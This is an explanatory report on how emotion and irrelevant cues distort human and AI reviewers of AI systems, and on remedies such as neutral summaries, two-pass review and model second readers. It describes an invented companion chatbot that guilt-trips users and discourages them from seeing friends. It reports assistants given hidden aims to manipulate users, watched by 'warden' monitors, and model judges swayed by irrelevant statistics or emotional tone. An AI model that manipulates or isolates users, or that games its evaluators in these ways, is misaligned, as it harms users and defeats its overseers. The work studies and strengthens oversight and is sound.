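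How the form combines the scores also matters. Suppose a companion chatbot gets 9 out of 10 for warmth and 3 for safety. It passes if the rule is an average of at least 6, but if each score must be at least 6, it fails however warm it is. With a fixed limit, though, a reviewer who wants the chatbot released can raise a 5 to a 6. A manager who sees many scores exactly on the limit should have someone else score a sample. Even a precise limit can be wrong if the people who set it didn't consider how serious each kind of mistake would be.

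### Telling reviewers to disregard something

Telling reviewers to ignore emotional material takes almost no effort, but it is one of the least dependable measures. Wistrich and Rachlinski report that dozens of mock jury experiments have found no reliable way to make jurors disregard inadmissible evidence. Jurors sometimes ignore it as instructed, but at other times they pay it more attention or overreact to the instruction.

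In 1959, Dale Broeder described an early example of the backfire from the University of Chicago's jury project. Mock juries in an injury case awarded an average of $33,000 when the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when he said he was insured. When a lawyer objected to the mention of insurance and the judge told the jury to disregard it, the average was $46,000. In 1997, Kari Edwards and Tamara Bryan gave mock jurors an account of a murder defendant's earlier offence in either emotional or plain language. Jurors told to disregard the emotional account judged him more harshly than jurors who were free to use it. Telling jurors to disregard the plain account had no such effect.

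There are two common explanations. To suppress a thought, people have to keep checking for it, which brings it back to mind. They may also resent an order to ignore something that seems important to them.

Legal training doesn't reliably help people disregard information they shouldn't use. *The Psychology of Trial Judging* (Vidmar, 2011) describes a product liability experiment in which inadmissible information affected both judges and lay people, whether or not they had been told to disregard it. In a later series of experiments, judges failed to set aside several kinds of inadmissible evidence, but they did set aside evidence involving unlawful searches and confessions. Perhaps judges know those rules so well that they know exactly what to leave out and why.

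Explaining why evidence should be disregarded also seems to help lay people. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors largely ignored a wiretap recording when the judge excluded it because it was hard to make out, but not when he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies in 2006 and concluded that jurors may comply better when the judge explains the ruling. "Disregard the letter" is therefore a worse instruction than "Don't use the user's letter to estimate the error rate, because it describes one person and the log covers everyone".

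### Warning reviewers in advance

Warning reviewers before they see the material lets them prepare objections while they read instead of trying to undo an impression afterwards. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the research on forewarnings in 2003 and found that people who expected a persuasive message generally resisted it better. But some people moved towards the message's position before hearing it, apparently to avoid looking easily led later. A reviewer who expects manipulation may also reject true statements along with false ones, so a warning can make reviewers more skeptical without making them better at telling the two apart. It is safer to warn about a specific feature and give people something to do about it, as the accuracy prompts for moderators did.

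Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on a forewarning of this kind. It requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "remain aware" of their own possible automation bias. The text adopted in 2024 mentions no other influence on their judgement, such as emotion, sympathy, vividness or stories.

Other parts of the article arguably cover them indirectly, since overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to override it or stop the system. A reviewer too fond of a chatbot to stop it can't do that properly. But an organisation could train its overseers about automation bias alone and reasonably believe it had dealt with the one bias the law mentions. Article 14 also includes a design measure that doesn't depend on reviewers being aware of their biases. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two people must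 separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

### Breaks, rotation and discussion

The best-known evidence for breaks comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and colleagues. They reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a meal. Critics pointed out that the boards didn't hear cases in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, and the study didn't test which rulings were right, only how lenient they were.

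The choice of break activity may matter less than managers hope. *HateBuffer* mentions one experiment in which videos of landscapes and baby animals improved the mood of people labelling footage of car accidents, and another in which similar images did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text. Breaks are worth having for the reviewers' sake, whether or not they improve the verdicts.

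The case for rotating people between upsetting and ordinary work rests on argument rather than evidence. Rotation would fit the protective practices that Pendse and colleagues propose for red-teamers, but it can reduce accuracy. A red-teamer who has spent two months on self-harm conversations may recognise a coded phrase that a newcomer would miss. And if everyone takes a turn on the worst material, rotation spreads the exposure without reducing the total.

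Discussion can correct an error or make it worse. Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller found in 1978 that an annoying lawyer affected mock jurors' individual judgements, but that the effect faded once they had talked about the evidence. In a 2000 study by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Kahneman, however, outraged people seem to have made each other more severe. About 3,000 people on some 500 mock juries set punitive damages, and in 27% of the juries, the group's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

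The difference probably depends on whether the emotional material swayed some members or all of them. Reviewers should therefore privately write down their verdict and reason before they talk. The group can then see its real disagreements, and the manager can later check whether discussion moved people towards the known answers on planted cases.

### When tone is the thing to judge

A reviewer who reads only a neutrally worded summary of a conversation could miss what is wrong with it. A companion chatbot can isolate a teenager without stating anything false, and a cold reply to a grieving user can do harm even if each sentence is correct. The lower severity scores in *HateBuffer* suggest that the risk of missing harm isn't just theoretical.

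Better summaries are part of the answer. A neutral summary should record what each message does and leave out only how it sounds. Suppose a user tells his chatbot that he is going out, and it replies, "Again? I'll just sit here in the dark, then. Have fun with the people who forgot your birthday." A poor summary would be "The chatbot comments on the user's plans". A better one is "The chatbot says it will be alone while the user is out, and reminds him that his friends forgot his birthday". This keeps the appeal to guilt and the attack on his friends, but it loses the sulky tone and can't convey what it is like to get such a message every evening.

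The objection is therefore right that reviewers need to read the original at some point. A two-pass review would let them do so after recording a first verdict. This proposal combines sequential unmasking with the click-to-reveal design, and nobody has tested it.

Before the review, the manager writes down which aspects of tone count against a system and which don't. A language model drafts a neutral version of each conversation, and someone who won't be judging the conversations checks it against the original. Each reviewer reads the neutral version, gives a verdict and a confidence rating, and can't edit either afterwards. The reviewer then reads the original and gives a second verdict. If the verdicts differ, the reviewer has to quote the passage responsible and name the criterion it meets, or identify a fact that the neutral version left out. Another person checks every changed verdict.

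### A release review of a companion chatbot

In this invented case, a company wants to release a companion chatbot, and its reviewers have 200 conversations from a trial with adult volunteers. A conversation fails if the chatbot gives dangerous advice, makes the user feel guilty for leaving or discourages contact with other people. Warmth, humour and the sadness of the user's situation don't affect the verdict. The company has agreed in writing to hold back the release if the evidence shows a failure rate above 5%.

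On the neutral versions, reviewers fail 12 conversations. After reading the originals, they change 13 verdicts.

| Change | Reviewer's reason | Number | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to fail | The tone made the user feel guilty or discouraged him from seeing people | 6 | Accept |
| Pass to fail | The neutral version left out a dangerous suggestion | 2 | Accept |
| Pass to fail | The user's story was "heartbreaking" | 2 | Restore the pass |
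| Fail to pass | The neutral version left out the chatbot's correction | 1 | Accept |
| Fail to pass | The chatbot "obviously cares about him" | 2 | Restore the failure |

The reviewers' second verdicts contain 12 + 10 − 3 = 19 failures, and the verdicts after the check contain 12 + 8 − 1 = 19. The totals match, but four conversations have different verdicts. The effects of pity for two users and affection for the chatbot had cancelled each other out, so the failure rate alone showed no sign of either. The individual verdicts matter because engineers use the failed conversations to find out what to fix.

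The second pass also changes the decision. Twelve failures in 200 is 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%, so reviewing only the neutral versions couldn't have shown that the rate was above the limit. Nineteen failures is 9.5%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 14%, all of it above the limit. Six of the accepted changes were about tone, so the objection to neutral wording is correct here. The company should hold the release until it has dealt with the guilt and tested the chatbot on new conversations.

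Real reviewers would seldom be so candid about their reasons. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character, although it strongly predicted their decisions. A reviewer moved by a widower's story may sincerely write that the chatbot's answer was "inadequate". The checker should therefore ask whether the quoted passage supports the stated criterion, and the manager should include some paired versions to see whether the group as a whole fails more answers when the story is sad.

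Reviewers may also be reluctant to change their first verdict, since that means extra writing and admitting they were wrong. To test this, the manager could send the original versions of 50 conversations to reviewers who haven't seen the neutral versions. At a 9.5% failure rate, about five of the 50 should fail, so a check this small would reveal only a large difference.

Reading everything twice could nearly double the time a review takes, not counting the work of preparing and checking the neutral versions. That extra work is reasonable for a release decision but makes little sense for a preference rater with a few minutes per comparison. For these raters, the money is probably better spent on a reference to check facts against.

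### The evidence for each measure

The table shows whether researchers have tested each measure on AI reviewers, tested it on another profession, or only argued for it. None has been tested on AI reviewers as a remedy for emotional distortion. The table also marks studies in which lay people stood in for professionals.

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Main finding or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving material out | Another profession: judges, and lay people as jurors | People struggle to ignore what they have seen, but omission can remove something important |
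| Blurring or greyscale | Another profession: moderators, and lay people as moderators | Fixed blurs reduce accuracy; adjustable ones don't seem to; effects on mood are mixed |
| Neutral wording | Another profession: mostly lay people as moderators | Similar accuracy, lower severity ratings, no better mood |
| Facts before emotional context | Mostly argued, from forensic science | Context biases examiners; direct evidence that reordering helps is thin |
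| A case manager who filters the file | Only argued, from forensic science | Depends on the manager's own judgement |
| Deciding in stages | Another profession: lay people as jurors | Fewer findings of liability but higher awards |
| Separate scores before an overall verdict | Another profession: job interviewers | Structured interviews predict performance better, for several possible reasons |
| Written criteria and limits | Another profession: lay people choosing a police chief | Committing to criteria first removed a bias |
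| Telling people to disregard something | Another profession: judges, and lay people as jurors | Unreliable and can backfire; giving a reason may help |
| Forewarning | Lay people only | More resistance to persuasion, which may include true claims |
| Breaks | Another profession: parole boards and moderators | Effects on accuracy unknown |
| Rotation | Only argued | May lose expertise |
| Private verdicts before discussion | Only argued, from mock juries | Discussion can reduce or enlarge a shared error |
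| Two-pass review | Only argued | The first verdict may discourage justified changes |

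## Using AI models as second readers or in place of human reviewers

Most of the measures in the last table are meant to protect human reviewers from material that might sway them. A review manager could instead give some of the reading to a language model, which doesn't tire and presumably won't be upset by a widower's story. But distortion doesn't depend on what the reader feels, so a model with no feelings could still fail a paired-version test.

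Some of the evidence in this section is direct, because models already grade other models' outputs. The courtroom experiments apply by analogy. In the experiment where people got advice from a second model, the participants were members of the public.

### A model decides the war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the appeal in which US federal judges had favoured the repentant defendant. The model read the agreed facts, the briefs and the statute in full. The precedent and the trial judgment were too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of them. The researchers ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often the model and the judges upheld the conviction. (The percentages in the last two rows follow from the paper's regression results.)

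| Precedent and defendant | GPT-4o | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction, sympathetic | 100% | 40% |
| Supports conviction, unsympathetic | 96% | 100% |
| Supports reversal, sympathetic | 80% | 83% |
| Supports reversal, unsympathetic | 72% | 88% |

GPT-4o responded to the precedent and treated the two defendants similarly. It differed greatly from the judges only in the first row, where 40% appears to mean four judges out of ten. The 25 runs show only how much one model's answer varies when the question is repeated, so they aren't equivalent to a sample of 25 judges.

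The model also upheld about three quarters of the convictions when precedent supported reversal, and Posner and Saran suspect that it leans towards affirming the lower court's ruling. When they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar instead of as a judge, it disagreed with the court much more often in those cases. A model used as a second reader probably shouldn't see the first reader's verdict before it gives its own.

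An AI second reader could be good at catching slips. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse although their written reasons suggested they meant to uphold the conviction. GPT-4o's decisions always matched its reasons.

Posner and Saran first posted the study in January 2025 and repeated it with newer models for the 2026 version. In eight sets of runs, the models read every document in full. Three of the eight showed a sympathy effect like the judges', one showed the reverse and four showed none. GPT-4.1 showed the effect at one randomness setting but not at another. None of the sets that used summaries showed the effect. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising removed the subtle cues about the defendant's character, but those cues were in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o read word for word. Differences between models, or chance, seem more likely explanations.

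Even GPT-4o's detachment depended on its instructions. With the scholar prompt, the defendant's character affected its decisions (p = .012), although according to the paper, the model became harsher on the sympathetic defendant.

### Right every time, but by whose standard?

In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in a study by Klerman and Spamann. Versions of the case varied the legal test, the place of the accident and how sympathetic each side was, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

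That gap doesn't measure how far sympathy misled the judges, because Klerman and Spamann had found no evidence of a sympathy effect in the same case. In a lecture summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that some judges made mistakes about the facts or the law. Others may have preferred a result they thought fairer.

Posner and Saran argue that an experienced judge can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, and that this apparent weakness may be a strength. They also point out that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as law students did. They take the resemblance as a sign that the model is a worse judge than experienced humans, since few people would want students to replace judges.

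The inference from students to models is weak, because students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's character. Posner and Saran also acknowledge that nobody has an objective standard for which decisions in their experiment were better. They do discuss one study that came closer to having one. New York judges setting bail may consider only the risk that a defendant will flee, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that following a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime.

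Many AI reviews are more like the bail decisions than the war crimes appeal, because the organiser can plant outputs with known faults. A rater who departs from the criteria and accepts an answer that recommends honey for a ten-month-old is making a mistake. But if the criteria miss a harm, as with the chatbot that isolated a teenager, a model that applies them perfectly will pass the harmful output, and a person would be right to object.

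In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran had Claude summarise their first study. Claude wrote that a model could be valuable where strict rules are desirable and emotion might cloud judgement, but Posner and Saran added that they doubted there were many such cases. They may be right about courts, but preference rating for accuracy, which happens thousands of times a day, is surely one such case.

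### Consistent jurors with familiar biases

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, gave three models the transcript of a mock sexual assault trial that people had judged in an earlier experiment. Across 2,304 responses, each model's estimates of the probability of guilt varied much less than people's. The standard deviations were 3 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 22 to 32 for people. We would expect some of this difference when one model answers repeatedly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent of the three, also ran at a lower randomness setting.

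The models rated guilt slightly more probable than people did (64 against 59 on average), but they convicted in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people. They evidently had a higher threshold for convicting, so replacing people with these models would lead to fewer convictions even if the models were no better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

Like the human jurors, the models were harsher on White defendants than on Black ones, and much harsher when there were five accusers instead of one. Race isn't evidence of guilt, though the number of accusers may be. The models also convicted more often when the accuser had waited five years to report the assault than when she had waited 35, while the delay had little effect on the human jurors. Averaging over more answers won't remove a consistent bias in models, just as it won't in human raters.

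None of these features is an emotional appeal. Two studies tested material that comes closer, and models responded to it, though not always as people do. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves the impression of everything else, but more prone to see a victim as a morally better person. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which gave model jurors different personal profiles, emotional statements by defendants helped in some cases and backfired in others.

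### A taste for calculations

People and models can also disagree about what makes a good argument. For *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote persuasive messages in four styles. Two of the styles used the same reasoning, but one put it in everyday language and the other showed the calculations. In a blind comparison, 25 AI researchers favoured the everyday version overall, particularly for its emotional resonance. Four model judges leaned towards the version with calculations.

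The researchers hadn't made a mistake, since the questions were about how persuasive and how moving the messages were. But another of He and colleagues' experiments suggests that a judge that prefers structured logic isn't safer for a review, even if it sounds safer. They tried to persuade the model DeepSeek-V3.2 with correct calculations, incorrect ones, or irrelevant ones in the same format. Each cell in the table shows how often the model agreed, out of 100 scenarios.

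| Calculations in the message | Model told about the persuasion theory | Model not told |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Incorrect | 56% | 26% |
| Irrelevant | 75% | 47% |

Wrong calculations often failed to sway DeepSeek, but irrelevant ones swayed it nearly as much as relevant ones, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. A system under review could therefore sway such a judge with irrelevant statistics, much as a sad story might sway a person. Replacing the human reviewer with a model would change which irrelevant features matter, and the manager would need new paired versions to find them.

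### How emotional wording changes a model's verdict

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) is the best recent test of emotional tone. It tested seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Each model compared two answers to a maths or science question. Both answers reached the right result, but one was clearer and more coherent. An older model then rewrote one of them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

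The table shows how much the rewriting changed the share of verdicts in favour of the rewritten answer, in percentage points.

| Judge | Better answer made emotional | Worse answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −77 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −55 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −60 | −1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −70 | −2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −68 | −1 |
| Typical typed decision model | −58 | −1 |

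When the better answer had an emotional tone, the typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, which is worse than chance. Arena found the opposite among its voters, who preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones.

The right-hand column looks reassuring only because the judges had hardly ever chosen the worse answer before emotion was added. Anyone who added emotion only to bad answers, to see whether the judges would then accept them, would have concluded that these judges were almost immune to it. Tests of people that add emotion only to bad answers can mislead in the same way.

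Some of the change may not be error. One angry rewrite opened with a question about whether things really had to be spelled out, and a parent helping with homework might well prefer the calmer answer. The judges had instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names, but the instructions didn't mention tone, and they listed helpfulness among the criteria. The figures also combine all four tones, and rewriting may have made the better answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues had no human verdicts on the same items, so they can't separate these explanations. A manager who wants a model to ignore tone should at least put that in the instructions, then test whether it works.

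In most of the other tests, irrelevant cues mainly changed verdicts that a typed decision model had been unsure about. Emotional tone also changed confident verdicts, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would miss many of the changed verdicts.

A panel of different models wouldn't help much either. Some of the emotional rewrites changed almost every language model's verdict and others changed almost none, even though the models came from several companies. Across all the tests, the prompts that the 2026 language models got wrong were largely the same ones that the typed decision models got wrong (a correlation of 0.95).

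### Wardens: a second model that advises the user

A model can also help without giving a verdict. Walsh's article on the consultants suggested using a separate model to criticise GPT-4's output, and *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea. In its experiments, a person discusses a decision they have to make with an assistant while a "warden" model reads the conversation. After each of the assistant's messages, the warden either sends the person a private warning or stays silent. It can't block or rewrite anything, and it can't see the assistant's private reasoning.

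In the human study, 120 online participants each made four decisions: which candidate to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to pitch to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden aim, such as selling a fund with high fees. Half of the conditions included a warden, which was an older, weaker model than the assistant.

The assistant with the hidden aim got its target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions, but only 19 points in hiring, where it wasn't statistically significant.

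The warden also lowered the success rate of honest assistants, by 8.6 points on average. In hiring, it often flagged discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it flagged sensible advice about expected returns as possible manipulation. Some of the drop was less serious than it sounds, because people who refused the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to share specific files instead.

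Whether the warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If a fraction *m* of assistants have a hidden aim, and both kinds of bad decision matter equally, the benefit and the cost balance when

35.0 × *m* = 8.6 × (1 − *m*),

which gives an *m* of about 0.20. Half of the assistants in the study were manipulative. If only one in a hundred were, then in 10,000 conversations the warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and cause about 850. A manipulated decision would have to be about 24 times as harmful as a needlessly cautious one to justify it. That could be true for a release decision, and a red-teamer who is deliberately provoking a model to manipulate people will also meet manipulation far more often than an ordinary user.

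The study doesn't show which part of the warden's behaviour helped. The warden's advice may have been good, or people may have become warier because something was watching. In simulations where models played the users, telling those models to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some of the wardens, but Wachowiak and colleagues didn't try that with people. The simulations also suggest that the warden needn't be powerful. Manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. But individual simulated users were poor predictors of what real people did.

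### Three places for a model in a review

A manager could let a model judge a case alone, have it prepare a neutral summary for a person, or have the model and a person both judge the case and send their disagreements to someone else. Nobody has compared how well these three options protect against emotional distortion.

Letting the model judge alone is the cheapest option and removes the human reviewer's sympathy entirely. The failure to look for is a consistent bias, such as marking down good answers because they sound upset. A single model applies its bias to the whole set, whereas people's biases differ somewhat from person to person. The judge may also share an error with the model under review. If both learned the same outdated dose of a medicine, the judge will confidently mark it correct. Lukassen and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and colleagues showing that models favour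 their own outputs, so using a model to review itself or a closely related model is particularly risky.

A neutral summary leaves the verdict to a person, but it can omit what is wrong with a conversation, as happened in the companion chatbot's review. The model may also correct a fault while summarising, as the models in the *RATE* study did with typos. If the chatbot recommended 50 milligrams and the summary gives the correct dose of 5, the reviewer will approve an answer the chatbot never gave. The manager can measure this problem by planting known faults in some transcripts and counting how many still appear in the summaries. Quoting all figures and recommendations word for word would prevent some of these errors.

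Flagging disagreements between the reviewer and the model seems the best default, provided that each reaches a verdict before seeing the other's. Otherwise the reviewer may defer to the model. Participants in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, even though it sometimes gave bad advice.

The failure here is a mistake that both make, because it raises no flag. Suppose a review contains 100 defective answers, of which the reviewer wrongly accepts 20 and the model 15. (These numbers are invented.)

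| | Independent errors | Largely shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Defective answers that both accept | 3 | 12 |
| Disagreements sent to a third person | 29 | 11 |

In the second column, the manager sees fewer disagreements and might conclude that the review is going well, even though four times as many defects are getting through. The manager can't detect this from the agreement rate, and needs planted faults or an expert who checks a random sample of the cases on which the reviewer and model agreed.

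This arrangement benefits from the different biases of people and models. A rater may accept the warm answer that recommends honey, while a model that marks down emotional language may reject it. The disagreement then leads a third person to look up infant botulism. If the warm answer is correct, the model's objection takes up only a few minutes of that person's time. The wrong answer most likely to get past both is probably calm, assertive and full of figures, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text and He and colleagues' model often accepted irrelevant calculations. The planted faults should include many answers of this kind.
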